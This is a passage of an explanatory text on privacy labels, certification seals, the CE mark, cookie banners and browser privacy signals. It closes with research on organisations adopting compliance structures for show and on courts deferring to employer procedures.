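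A label can also help regulators tighten a minimum standard over time. Because the EU's refrigerator label and cap use the same index, officials can check the product database to see how many models a stricter cap would remove before they propose it. The label also gives makers a reason to reach the next efficiency class, which makes a later cap at that class's limit cheaper to meet. Buettner and Kesselring's finding that the 2014 standard was too lenient suggests that regulators do not always tighten standards as far as they could. However, a label can also make a weak standard easier to defend, because officials can say that buyers can use it to choose something better.

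## Who vouches for the mark: privacy labels, privacy seals and the CE mark

In the camera example, we assumed that a camera with the security mark was secure. There are three common ways to vouch for that. The firm can award itself the mark, which is called self-declaration. A separate body can award it, usually for a fee that the firm pays. Or a public authority can award it, as in Los Angeles, where county inspectors grade restaurants.

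The arrangements differ in what a false mark costs the firm that shows it. Suppose the firm gains G from the false mark, is caught with probability p, and then loses L. The firm profits on average whenever G is greater than p × L. For example, a false mark that brings in €50,000 is profitable on average if the firm has a 1% chance of losing €1 million, because the expected loss is only €10,000.

### A privacy policy for browsers to read

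In 2002 the World Wide Web Consortium published P3P, the Platform for Privacy Preferences, as part of an industry effort to regulate itself. It let a website describe its privacy practices in code, so that a browser could compare them with the user's preferences. A short version, the compact policy, used tokens of three or four characters to summarise what the site did with cookies, the small files that let a site recognise a returning browser. By default, Internet Explorer 6 to 8 rejected cookies from third parties, such as advertisers, if the cookies lacked a compact policy.

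Internet Explorer could therefore block cookies from a site with no policy but accept them from a site with a meaningless one. In *Token Attempt*, Leon, Cranor and colleagues (2010) collected compact policies from 33,139 websites and found errors in 11,176 (34%). Internet Explorer let the cookies through for 98% of the faulty policies. The tokens declared what a site did, so leaving out any token for the type of data collected amounted to stating that the site collected none. Thousands of sites used the same invalid policy, which people had recommended as a way around the blocking.

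Some errors were harmless typing mistakes, and companies with many sites repeated the same errors. Counting each domain once lowers the error rate to 24%. But the researchers' software only checked whether a policy followed the rules of the format, so it did not catch false policies that were correctly formatted.

Lying carried little risk. Cranor (2002) had warned on a P3P mailing list that adding a token meaning, in effect, "just kidding" would break the specification, and that regulators could treat such a policy as deceptive. Yet by 2010 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, had taken no action over a machine-readable policy. (Later browser signals, which the next section covers, send the user's wishes to the site instead.)

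### Privacy labels in the app stores

Software could also turn a site's P3P code into a table for people to read. Kelley, Bresee and colleagues (2009) designed such a privacy label by borrowing from food, energy and warning labels. After two focus groups, they tested the label in a laboratory on 24 people, who found information in it faster and more accurately than in ordinary privacy policies. Crompton (2010), in *Better Formats for Privacy Notices*, reports that a standardised table again worked best in a follow-up online study with 764 participants. These studies showed that people could use an accurate label but did not test whether firms would fill one in accurately.

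Apple added privacy labels to its app store in December 2020, and Google's equivalent, the Data Safety section, took effect in July 2022. Apple's label covers 32 items of data, such as precise location, and six purposes, such as advertising. It also distinguishes data used to track people or linked to their identity from data that is neither. Google's label covers 38 types of data and distinguishes collecting data from sharing it with third parties (*Disclosure Divergence*, 2026). Developers fill in the forms for both stores, and Apple has said that it does not verify the answers.

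Researchers have checked the answers by running apps and recording what the apps do. *Lalaine* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2022) tested iPhone apps. *Abandon All Hope Ye Who Enter Here* (Arkalakis, Diamantaris and colleagues, 2024) and *Enabling Multilingual Privacy Policy Audits* (Moran, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested Android apps. *AVP-Inspect* (Xiong, Simhadri and colleagues, 2026) tested apps for Apple's Vision Pro headset.

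| Study | Apps tested | What counted as a mismatch | Apps with a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | 5,102 | Data sent without a declaration, or with a wrong or missing purpose | 67% |
| Arkalakis and colleagues | Almost 5,000 | Data accessed or shared without a declaration | 81% |
| Moran and colleagues | 2,441 | Data sent without a declaration | 7.7% |
| Xiong and colleagues | 324 | Data sent that the label, privacy policy or developer's technical declaration omitted or denied | 58% |

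The rates differ so much mainly because the studies measured different things. Xiao and colleagues started with 366,685 apps and picked out those that handled sensitive data or had labels at odds with their privacy policies, so 67% is not an estimate for the whole store. In a comparison with manual testing, 89% of the mismatches their tool flagged were real, but it found only 61% of those that existed.

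The 81% figure is probably too high as a measure of rule-breaking. Arkalakis and colleagues found that 69.2% of apps accessed data they had not declared collecting, but Google requires a declaration only when data leaves the phone. An app that reads a user's location and keeps it on the phone would count as a mismatch. When the researchers looked at network traffic, 43.1% of apps shared data without declaring it. Google also exempts some transfers, including those to a developer's service providers and those the user agrees to in the app. A label can therefore follow Google's rules and still mislead a user who takes it as a full list of the data an app accesses and shares.

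The 7.7% figure is probably too low. Moran and colleagues ran each app for only five minutes, and they checked labels for fewer kinds of data than privacy policies. Their check of the policies found omissions in 22.5% of apps. Labels and policies disagreed in 70.8% of the 2,047 apps that had both, most often because the policy mentioned data that the label left out. In *PrivPRISM*, Silva, Denipitiyage and Mahanti (2026) found the same pattern when they compared disclosures with the code of mobile games. Privacy policies disclosed 66.8% of the potential accesses to sensitive data, and Data Safety declarations disclosed 36.4%. Undeclared data flows are common, but none of these studies gives a reliable rate for a whole app store.

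Developers can also declare too much. *Do Android App Developers Accurately Report Collection of Privacy-Related Data?* (2024) examined 70 Data Safety forms by hand, and 11% listed every type of data or nearly every purpose. Instagram's form listed every type. Declaring too much protects the developer from a charge of hiding something, but users cannot compare apps whose forms list everything. Khandelwal, Nayak and colleagues, in *Unpacking Privacy Labels*, found both over-reporting and under-reporting among 1.1 million Android apps.

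### Mistakes, lies and their price

Many false labels seem to be mistakes. Developers build apps with other companies' code for analytics, advertising or payments, and may not know what data that code sends. Some of these companies publish guides to filling in Apple's label, but Xiao and colleagues found that 14 of the 18 guides they checked were incomplete, wrong or vague. The analytics firm Flurry collected precise locations through 76 apps, but its guide did not advise developers to declare any location data.

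Ignorance does not explain every mismatch. Arkalakis and colleagues traced mismatches to the app's own code in 41% of cases. In the iPhone study, the developers of 347 apps gave "app functionality" as the purpose of data that went to advertising. Users deciding whether to install an app would find "app functionality" a more acceptable reason than advertising. Some of those developers may have chosen the wrong box carelessly, and intent cannot be determined from traffic records.

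The consequences of a violation are slight. Xiong and colleagues reported their findings to Apple, which reproduced them. They found contact details for the developers of 119 of the 188 apps with violations and had received 10 replies by publication. Two developers agreed to correct or refine their disclosures. Others replied that their labels already covered the data, or that they had relied on the supplier's guide.

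A false label could still lead to a lawsuit. Law360's *App Store ‘Nutrition Labels’ Raise New Privacy Risks for Cos* (2021) notes that the law does not require these labels but each company is responsible for its own. States can also sue over other statements in app stores. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Announces Lawsuit Against TikTok* describes a case over alleged misrepresentations behind the app's rating for ages 13 and up. A prosecutor could try the same with a privacy label, but would first need to know that it was false.

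### Seals that websites pay for

Paying an outside body to check should make a false mark harder to get. TRUSTe, the best-known privacy certifier of the early web, sold seals that sites displayed on their registration and checkout pages. Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (2009) compared about half a million popular sites with and without TRUSTe's seal, and did the same for a stricter rival, BBBOnLine.

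He judged the sites with data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited them automatically. It gave each web form its own email address and counted the junk mail that followed, and it installed the programs a site offered and scanned for spyware. (Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.)

| | Trustworthy | Untrustworthy | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe seal | 874 | 50 | 5.4% |
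| No TRUSTe seal | 515,309 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine privacy seal | 284 | 3 | 1.0% |
| No BBBOnLine privacy seal | 515,898 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

A seal should raise a visitor's trust only if good sites are more likely to have it than bad ones. TRUSTe's seal was on 0.17% of trustworthy sites and 0.38% of untrustworthy ones, so a visitor who knew these rates should have trusted a site slightly less for showing it. The gap remained after Edelman controlled for popularity and type of site, and when he looked only at sites with forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail. Sites with BBBOnLine's seal did better than average, but only three of the 287 were untrustworthy, so the difference could be chance.

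Economists call it adverse selection into certification when the firms that most want a certificate deserve it least. Suppose a privacy seal costs $5,000 a year and brings $2,000 of extra profit to a shop that customers already trust, but $10,000 to a dubious site that needs the reassurance. Only the dubious site buys it. If the certifier rejected 60% of dubious applicants and kept their fees, the dubious site's expected gain would fall to $4,000, less than the fee, and it would stop applying.

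TRUSTe had little short-term reason to be that strict, because it earned a fee for each site it certified. It relied mainly on sites' self-assessments and had revoked two certificates in ten years. None of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003 led it to require a change at any member site. Edelman also found that its membership had deteriorated. By his measure, none of the 28 sites it certified in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. But he had to judge the earlier members by their later behaviour, because nobody had measured them at the time.

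TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of Edelman's study, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to change something first. Both claims can be true without contradicting Edelman's result, because TRUSTe's rules were about privacy policies and did not limit how much email a site sent or what its downloads did. One certified site that offered "free" gifts generated 485 emails a week to a test address. The site may have complied with TRUSTe's rules, but a visitor who saw the seal would hardly have expected so many emails.

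In November 2014 the FTC announced that TRUSTe had agreed to settle charges of deception. TRUSTe had promised to recheck every certified company each year, but according to the complaint it skipped the check more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. It paid $200,000, less than $200 for each missed check, while a seal could cost a site up to $7,999 a year. The FTC (2015) made the order final the following March. The settlement imposed nothing on the companies that had displayed seals without a current review.

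BBBOnLine's certification was stricter, but its detailed reviews led to delays and a backlog. It issued only 631 privacy seals before closing the programme to new applicants.

### The CE mark

Refrigerators, toys, phone chargers and heart valves sold in the EU carry the CE mark. By putting it on a product, the manufacturer declares that the product meets all applicable EU requirements and takes responsibility for its compliance. The mark is not a grade, and it does not mean that an authority has approved the product.

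For many products, including refrigerators, the manufacturer does its own assessment, keeps a technical file and signs a declaration. Riskier products need an outside check by a notified body, an organisation that a national government has assessed and reported to the European Commission. Toymakers can usually assess their own toys if they follow European standards that cover all the relevant risks, and otherwise need a notified body. Makers of the simplest medical devices can mostly declare compliance themselves, while makers of implants cannot. Where a notified body monitors production, its four-digit number appears beside the mark. (The EU's AI Act extends the CE mark to high-risk AI systems, a subject for a later section.)

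The manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body, as websites did with TRUSTe. National authorities can also test products on the market and order unsafe ones withdrawn. In principle, the CE mark combines all three arrangements.

The CE mark did not stop the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) from selling breast implants filled with cheap industrial silicone instead of the gel in its approved design. Hundreds of thousands of women around the world received its implants. The German notified body TÜV Rheinland had certified PIP's design file and quality system. It made eight visits to the company between 1998 and 2008, all announced in advance, but did not test the implants or examine PIP's business records, which could have shown purchases of the wrong silicone. The French medical regulator discovered the fraud when it inspected the factory in 2010.

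PIP collapsed that year, and in 2013 a French court sentenced its founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison. The company had no money to compensate patients, so many sued TÜV Rheinland. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the Court of Justice held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records, but had to take all necessary steps if there was evidence that a device might not comply. The court left compensation to national law, and Germany's highest civil court then rejected Elisabeth Schmitt's claim. French courts reached conflicting decisions, and in 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV Rheinland negligent.

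Patients outside France also had trouble getting compensation from PIP's insurer, whose policy covered only harm that occurred in France. The Court of Justice held in 2020 that the EU's general ban on discrimination by nationality did not apply to that limit.

The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices closed some of these gaps. Notified bodies must make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and test samples of the devices. Manufacturers must have enough financial cover for their potential liability. Both changes make a false mark more expensive, because the visits and tests raise the chance of discovery and the financial cover ensures there is money to pay.

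### Icons for privacy

Article 12(7) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets organisations add standardised icons to their privacy notices to give people an overview of how they will use personal data. Article 12(8) lets the European Commission decide what information the icons should present and how to standardise them. By May 2025, seven years after the GDPR took effect, the Commission had not used this power. In 2018, the EU's data protection authorities had advised that extensive research into whether icons worked should come first.

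California's experience supports that advice. Its privacy law gives people the right to stop businesses selling their personal information, and the state wanted an icon for that choice. Hana Habib, Lorrie Cranor and colleagues tested candidates in user studies and found that icons with dollar signs made some people think of payments. A blue icon that resembled a switch worked best when paired with the words "Privacy Options". In February 2020 the state's attorney general proposed a different design, a red switch, which some people in further tests mistook for a working control. The attorney general dropped it, and in 2021 California adopted the blue icon as an optional addition to the opt-out link.

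The California icon does not indicate how much data a business collects, so the business has less to falsify. It can mislead only if the link beside it does not work, which anyone can test by clicking. A GDPR icon meaning "we do not share your data" would have the same problem as an app label, because the person seeing it could not check whether it was true.

### Making a false mark expensive

App stores could catch more inaccurate privacy labels with few resources. Xiao and colleagues' tool needed 185 seconds to test an app, so checking all 366,685 apps in their collection would take 785 days on one phone, or about eight days on a hundred. About one in ten of its findings was wrong, so developers would need a way to appeal, and apps that require a login would need manual testing. Xiong and colleagues recommend that Apple compare apps' traffic with their declarations during review and penalise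 repeated violations.

Public enforcement can be limited even when a mark is compulsory. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) describes American nutrition labelling as a system that leaves much of the work to private companies, in which officials have far too little capacity to check the hundreds of thousands of claims on the market. An agency that can check only a few products needs large penalties to deter false marks. In the example at the start of this section, a firm gained €50,000 from a false mark. To deter it, the penalty would have to exceed €5 million if the chance of discovery were 1%, but only €250,000 if it were 20%. Small app developers could not pay €5 million, so for them more frequent checks are the only realistic deterrent.

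When certifiers are paid, the penalty also has to apply to them. Edelman suggests making certifiers liable when they fall short of a reasonable standard of care, and having regulators publish the complaints they receive. Liability would give a certifier a reason to turn away a customer despite the fee.

An authority can check a refrigerator's stated electricity use by measuring it again in a test room. Some claims on privacy labels are harder to check. A phone test can reveal that an app sends a device's identifier to a company, but not whether the company then links it to a person's name, because any linking happens on the company's servers. Xiao and colleagues therefore left that part of Apple's label out of their study. To check it, an inspector would need access to the company's records.

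## Cookie banners and privacy signals

Firms use cookie banners to ask people for permission before using their data, whereas privacy labels describe what firms do with it. EU law forbids most tracking without that permission, so the banner is backed by a substantive rule. How well that rule protects people in practice depends on how firms ask and what they do after a refusal.

### What a tracking cookie does

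Suppose a news site carries advertisements from a company, AdCo. When a reader opens an article, the browser fetches the advertisement from AdCo's server, which sends back a cookie containing an identifier, such as 7F3K. If the reader later visits a shoe shop that also works with AdCo, the browser sends 7F3K back to AdCo. AdCo can then tell, without knowing the reader's name, that the person who read the article is now looking at running shoes. With enough partner sites, it can build a profile of the reader and charge advertisers more to reach them.

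Many cookies do nothing like this. A shop's own cookie may just remember what is in the basket.

### From a legal duty to a pop-up

The EU's 2002 ePrivacy Directive at first let sites store information on people's devices unless the user objected, but a 2009 amendment required consent beforehand. *A Cross-Country Analysis of GDPR Cookie Banners* (Nouwens, Kristensen and colleagues, 2025) traces the change to a scandal over music CDs that secretly installed anti-piracy software on buyers' computers. The rule therefore covers any storing or reading of information on a device, unless it is strictly necessary for a service the user has asked for.

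The GDPR, which took effect in 2018, sets the standard for consent to cookies. Consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and expressed through a clear action. Withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it, and the firm must be able to prove that the person consented.

Neither the ePrivacy Directive nor the GDPR requires a banner, but a site that needs each visitor's recorded consent before it loads advertisements has few other ways to get it. Utz, Degeling and colleagues (2019) report in *(Un)informed Consent* that the share of popular European sites with a consent notice rose from 46% in January 2018 to 62% after the GDPR took effect. Since tracking cookies already needed consent before the GDPR, Nouwens and colleagues attribute the increase mainly to fear of fines.

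Firms called consent management platforms began selling ready-made banners, which largely standardised how banners looked and what they said, although regulators never prescribed either. In the 2025 survey by Nouwens and colleagues, platforms supplied at least 67% of banners, and four or five phrases accounted for nearly all the labels on each type of button. About 27% of refusal buttons had a confusing label such as "Accept necessary".

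### What happens after a click

Many platforms follow the Transparency and Consent Framework, which the advertising trade body IAB Europe published in April 2018. Matte, Bielova and Santos (2019), in *Do Cookie Banners Respect my Choice?*, studied the framework's first version.

When a reader clicks "Accept all", the platform creates a consent string, a short code that records the time, the platform, the purposes the reader accepted and the advertising companies that may rely on that consent. One string that researchers decoded, from the French magazine *Télérama*, covered all five of the framework's purposes at the time and a list of companies numbered up to 556. The platform stores the string in the browser, usually in a cookie. Advertisers' code on the page can then retrieve it from the platform, and other companies receive it in the web address of a request.

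Each company on the list may then use the reader's data for the agreed purposes. Adalytics' *Are ad tech vendors in Europe ignoring user consent signals?* lists ten purposes in a later version, including measuring advertising performance, building a profile to personalise content, and developing products.

When a reader refuses consent, the site often sends data to advertising companies anyway, with the refusal attached, and relies on them to discard it. *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026) describes this as a fundamental flaw in the design of online advertising. The string that records the reader's choice is a self-declaration, like an app's privacy label. A company that receives it cannot tell whether the reader clicked anything, and readers have no way to know whether the company obeyed it.

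Under the framework's rules, a string may record consent only after the user takes a clear action. Matte and colleagues found that 141 of 1,426 sites using the framework recorded consent before the visitor had made a choice. In closer tests of 560 sites, 38 gave no way to refuse and 27 recorded full consent after an explicit refusal. Including sites that selected options in advance, 54% had at least one suspected violation, though only a court could confirm that these broke the law. On 20 sites, the false consent was stored in a shared cookie that other sites' platforms could read, so refusing on one site could count as accepting on another.

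### How the design changes the answer

Utz and colleagues tested banners on 82,890 visitors to a German shopping site between November 2018 and March 2019. When the banner was a box in the bottom left corner, 37% of visitors responded to it, compared with 3% when it was a bar across the top. The box was more likely to cover what people were trying to read.

Pre-ticked boxes had an even larger effect. Of the visitors who made a decision on a banner that listed categories of cookies, 84% accepted all of them when the boxes were already ticked, and 0.16% did when the boxes were empty. Cookiebot, a consent platform, gave the researchers records of 3 million decisions on other sites, where the figures were 99% and 6%. Opinions about tracking cannot differ that much between two random groups of visitors, so most people must have submitted whatever the banner had selected.

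Wording had little effect. Slightly more people responded when the banner mentioned "cookies" instead of "your data", and a link to the privacy policy made no significant difference.

In a follow-up survey, 44 of the 61 people who had clicked the banner said they did so because it annoyed them. Of the 94 who described what they thought "Decline" would do, 28 expected to lose access to the site and 12 expected the site to behave as if they had accepted. Only about one in 270 invited visitors took part, so these answers may not be typical.

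The refusal button's position also affects how often people consent. Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, gave 40 people in the United States a browser extension that added consent pop-ups to the sites they normally visited. Moving the "Reject all" button off the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. Participants ended 93% of their interactions on the first page. Most of them were students, and the instructions had told them to expect pop-ups, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

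### What the audits found

The 2020 study also checked 680 popular British sites with banners from five large platforms. It set three minimum conditions: consent had to be explicit, refusing had to take no more clicks than accepting, and no optional box could be ticked in advance. Only 11.8% of the sites met all three.

Later audits covered far more sites. Nouwens and colleagues' 2025 survey examined 254,148 sites in 31 countries. *Using Salient Object Detection to Identify Manipulative Cookie Banners that Circumvent GDPR* (2025) classified banners by how their designs steer visitors. *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance* (Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues, 2026) used replayed archived web pages to follow 2,479 European sites that had a banner throughout 2018–2024.

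| Study | What counted as compliant | Share of banners |
|---|---|---|
| Nouwens and colleagues (2025) | Equally prominent accept and refuse buttons, detailed settings, nothing pre-ticked | 15% |
| *Using Salient Object Detection* | A design in line with laws and official recommendations, on EU sites or for EU visitors | Over 40% |
| Dimova and colleagues | A refuse button as well as an accept button | 2.9% in 2018, 30.7% in 2024 |

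The strictest definition gives the lowest figure. In the last row, the trend is more informative than the absolute figures, because the archives missed nearly half of the banners the researchers found by hand.

A well-designed cookie banner doesn't protect users' privacy if the site ignores their choices. *Automated Large-Scale Analysis of Cookie Notice Compliance* (Bouhoula, Kubicek and colleagues, 2024) examined 97,000 sites and estimated that 65.4% of those with a refusal option probably collected data after a refusal.

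*A Large-Scale Evaluation of Cookie Notice Privacy and Accessibility* (2026) counted requests to trackers. Sites with a banner sent an average of 43.4 before the visitor made any choice, 218.5 after the visitor accepted and 44.5 after the visitor refused. Refusing prevented most of the tracking but did not undo what had started before the visitor chose. On 62% of the 602 sites where the researchers managed to refuse, tracking was higher after refusal than before.

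The two findings are compatible. Bouhoula and colleagues counted sites that collected any data after a refusal, while the newer audit shows how much a refusal reduced collection. A site can break the rule and still track people much less when they refuse than when they accept.

According to *Intractable Cookie Crumbs* (2025), cookies that people accept on one site still go to trackers on other sites where they refuse. In the earlier example, a reader who accepts cookies on the news site and refuses them at the shoe shop may still send 7F3K to AdCo from both.

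### Rulings and fines

In October 2019, in a case against the German company Planet49, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a pre-ticked box does not give valid consent, and that this was already the law before the GDPR. In September 2019, 56% of the sites in the 2020 study had pre-ticked optional boxes. In the 2025 survey, 17% of banners with optional boxes on the first screen had any of them pre-ticked. The practice has probably declined, although the two studies measured different screens.

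In 2022 Belgium's data protection authority ruled against IAB Europe's consent framework. ProPrivacy reports that more than 1,000 companies had to delete data collected through it. A campaigner said the decision had freed Europeans from "consent spam", while IAB Europe called it legally wrong. In Sedefov's *IAB Europe, TCF and NOYB's War On Cookie Banners* (2021), the organisation's legal director had defended the framework as a tool for complying with the GDPR.

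In March 2024 the Court of Justice held that a consent string is personal data when a firm can link it to an identifier such as an IP address. It also held that IAB Europe can share responsibility for how sites record people's choices, but not automatically for what advertisers do with the data afterwards. The pop-ups and the framework are still in use.

On 31 December 2021 the French authority, CNIL, penalised Google and Meta because their banners let people accept with one click but made refusing harder. Google's fine was €150 million, according to *Cookiescanner* (2023). Google then changed its banner across the EU, and Meta made similar changes outside France.

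Dimova and colleagues found that refusal buttons spread quickly in France after these fines. There had been no similar rise after CNIL published its recommendation on cookies in 2020, or after the deadline for following it passed in 2021. However, refusal buttons also spread across Europe in 2022, so the rise in France may have been part of a wider trend, which the fines may have helped to start.

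Private complaints also led some sites to fix their banners. In May 2021 noyb, an Austrian privacy group, complained about 500 sites that used one platform's banners, and 42% had fixed the problems by August.

Researchers disagree about how much regulators achieved. Dimova and colleagues found that refusal buttons were more common in countries where the authority had published guidance (a correlation of 0.62) or handled more cases (0.42). Nouwens and colleagues (2025) found little evidence that guidance or fines mattered, while the choice of platform explained 18% of the variation. Their study is a snapshot, so it cannot show whether banners changed after a fine. The historical study by Dimova and colleagues can, but one of its authors works for CNIL. In its data, 43% of Slovak banners had a refusal button in 2024, slightly more than in France, even though Slovakia's authority had no recorded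 cookie cases.

It is less clear whether the GDPR reduced tracking overall. Matte and colleagues cite a study which found that third-party cookies fell by 22% around the time the law took effect, while third-party content, which can also track people, fell by only 2%.

### Do Not Track and Global Privacy Control

A browser could refuse tracking on its user's behalf, which would make most banners unnecessary. Under P3P, the earlier scheme, sites described their practices in code, and the browser had to rely on those descriptions. Under Do Not Track, proposed in 2009, the browser sent a signal to the site instead. Once a user switched it on, the browser added "DNT: 1" to every request.

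Every major browser adopted Do Not Track, but it never had legal force, according to *SoK* (2025), a review of research on web tracking. Firms could ignore it without penalty, and most did.

Global Privacy Control is technically almost the same, a single "1" attached to each request, but Californian law gives people a right to stop businesses selling or sharing their personal information, and the signal counts as using that right. California's 2022 settlement with the cosmetics chain Sephora established that ignoring the signal breaks the law. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) reports enforcement by the attorneys general of California, Colorado and Connecticut, and slow improvement in compliance.

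Compliance with the opt-out signal is still far from complete. In tests with the signal switched on, *One String to Rule Them All* (2026) found that about 47% of publishers recorded the opt-out, though some of the others may be too small for the law to cover. As in Europe, a recorded opt-out is only a message to advertisers. *Intractable Cookie Crumbs* found that the signal reduced the cookies that carry over between sites by 30%.

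The comparison suggests that a legal duty explains the different outcomes, but the two signals also differed in clarity. Firms never agreed on what Do Not Track required, whereas Global Privacy Control refers to a right that a statute defines. Do Not Track would have been hard to enforce even if a law had required firms to honour it.

From January 2027, California will require every browser to offer an opt-out signal, though users will still have to switch it on. Until now, people have had to choose a browser or extension that had one, which favours those who already know about tracking. Californian law allows tracking unless a person opts out, whereas EU law requires consent first. An American signal therefore changes what a firm may do, while a European one would mainly save people from repeated consent requests.

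### The European reform

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws. Article 88a would move the cookie rules into the GDPR, and Article 88b would require websites to obey machine-readable choices sent by browsers.

Dimova and colleagues support Article 88b because a single signal would give users more control, make banners more consistent and be easier for regulators to check. According to Euractiv's *Simplification des bannières de cookies*, nineteen digital rights groups in a campaign called "Kill the cookie banner" regard it as the only real simplification in the package. Rijo (2026) reports in *19 groups ask EU to re-insert the cookie banner fix* that they want the signal to be binding for each company and each purpose.

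That demand answers a legal objection to browser signals. The GDPR requires specific consent, and a general "yes" in a browser's settings barely specifies which company may do what, a problem that a general "no" does not have. Publishers object because sites that depend on targeted advertising would lose income if most people refused once and were never asked again. Another concern is the power that browser settings would give to the few companies that make nearly all browsers. Google, for example, makes the most popular browser and also sells advertising.

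The EU's member states, which negotiate through the Council, removed the browser duty in June 2026. Dachwitz (2026), in *Deutschland und Google wollen Cookie-Banner retten* ("Germany and Google want to save cookie banners"), describes intensive lobbying beforehand. The Council's final negotiating position, which ambassadors agreed on 21 October, drops both articles. It instead lists six purposes that would need no consent, such as counting visitors, and makes sites wait four months after a refusal before asking again (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*).

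The waiting period would help, but much less than a binding browser signal. Someone who regularly visits 40 sites and refuses cookies on all of them could still have to refuse 120 times a year with the waiting period, but would refuse only once with the signal.

As of December 2026, none of this is law. Members of the European Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, and the Parliament must adopt its own position before talks with the Council can begin. In *Daten-Omnibus*, Cornelißen (2026) expects this in February 2027.

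### Did banners give people anything?

One argument for banners is that they reduce tracking. If sites would otherwise track everyone as heavily as they now track people who accept, and half of visitors refuse, the consent rule cuts the average visit from 218 tracker requests to about 131, or by 40%. People who care about privacy and find the refusal button get a cut of about 80%. The rule also gave regulators and private groups a basis for cases against firms such as Google.

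Critics can answer that these gains depend on sites presenting the choice fairly, which most do not. If hiding the refusal button raises consent by 22 percentage points, it adds about 38 tracker requests to the average visit and cancels more than two fifths of the gain. Visitors cannot control the 43 requests that sites send before any choice is made. Banners also take up people's time and attention on every site, and some people wrongly believe that they must accept to enter a site.

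Banners may also have done harm by taking the place of substantive privacy protection. A firm can buy a banner and consider its obligations met while its pages track people as before. Nouwens and colleagues (2025) note that suppliers market their banners as a guarantee of compliance, although the law appears to prohibit much of the tracking behind them. A regulator can also spend its effort on the colour of buttons instead of on what companies do with the data.

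The strongest evidence that banners are a poor measure of people's wishes is that almost nobody allowed all tracking when they had to tick an empty box to allow it. A strictly enforced consent rule would therefore come close to a ban on tracking for advertising. Firms that depend on tracking have a strong incentive to keep the question on the screen and control how it looks, and a browser signal would take that control away.

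## When firms, courts and legislators accept the symbol in place of the result

A firm that buys a cookie banner but keeps tracking people can pass as compliant only if others accept the banner as privacy protection. Sociologists studied this kind of acceptance long before cookies existed, mostly in American workplaces and courts.

### Structures adopted for show

In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations often create departments, job titles and written procedures because outsiders expect them, whether or not they help with the work. Following every procedure to the letter would slow the work down, so staff keep the procedures separate from what they do each day. This separation, known as decoupling, can happen without anyone lying, because the manager who writes a procedure may believe in it and the colleagues who ignore it may never have read it.

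Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law (not the Edelman who studied privacy seals), applied the idea to civil rights. Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids discrimination at work but does not tell employers how to prevent it. In her account, personnel managers and company lawyers filled that gap. They treated the law mainly as a lawsuit risk and adopted measures they could show a court, such as antidiscrimination policies, equal opportunity offices and grievance procedures. Professionals copied these measures from one another until a large employer without them looked careless.

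Complaints then went first to the firm's own staff, who decided in practice what the law meant. When a dispute reached court, the firm's lawyers pointed to the procedures, and judges began to accept them as evidence that the firm had not discriminated. Edelman called this legal endogeneity, because the organisations the law was supposed to change ended up supplying its meaning. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), an article on her 2016 book, describes the result as practices that appear to prohibit discrimination but do little to change it.

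*When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) cites research showing that some structures did help women and minorities become managers. Agreements with the government that contained hiring or promotion goals and timetables were effective, and they committed the employer to a number that somebody outside the firm could check. Diversity training, diversity evaluations and networking programmes did little, and may even have harmed minority groups.

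### What judges accepted as proof

*When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) tested the claim about judges on a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination rulings from 1965 to 1999. The researchers took every fiftieth ruling from a legal database, and trained law students coded how the judge treated 45 kinds of structure. A judge counted as deferring if the ruling used a structure as evidence that the employer had not discriminated, either without asking whether the structure worked or despite strong evidence that it didn't.

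*Leopold v. Baccarat* (2000) shows how far courts could defer to a firm's procedures. An employee accused her immediate supervisor of harassment. The firm's procedure required her to complain first to that same supervisor, and it did not promise to protect her from retaliation. The court acknowledged these flaws but still ruled for the firm, because "any reasonable policy will do".

Judges deferred more often as the structures spread. In the district courts, where cases begin, they deferred in 20% to 30% of rulings in the 1970s and 1980s and in over 35% by 1999. In the appeals courts, the share rose from zero before 1980 to almost 30% by the mid-1990s. Edelman and colleagues found that deference was most common when the employee had little power, and when the judge had to rule on something nobody could observe directly, such as a manager's motive.

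In their later study of the same rulings, Krieger and colleagues found that each structure a judge accepted unexamined cut the employee's odds of winning anything by about two thirds, after controlling for the type of case, the court, the year and the judge's politics. An employee with an even chance of winning would drop to about 25%, or to about 23% if the judge had examined the structure and approved it. An unexamined structure therefore helped the employer nearly as much as one the judge had examined and approved. Judges also accepted nearly twice as many structures unexamined as they examined and approved.

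This association does not prove that deference decided the cases, because a judge may rule for the employer for other reasons and mention the policy afterwards. To test this, Krieger and colleagues looked separately at cases in which employers asked to win without a trial. In those cases judges may not draw inferences against the employee, so a judge consciously building a justification would have reason not to draw one from the policy. The association was just as strong, which suggests that many judges did not notice they were drawing an inference. It also held among rulings by the same judge, and was strongest for liberal judges, who otherwise favour employees.

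It is harder to rule out that employers with good procedures discriminate less, in which case the judges' shortcut would often give the right answer. The coding recorded whether a judge examined a procedure but did not assess whether the judge was right about it. Still, if the most common structures did little for women and minorities, their existence was poor evidence that a particular employer had not discriminated. Whichever way the causation runs, employers can conclude from such rulings that a policy on paper is a good defence.

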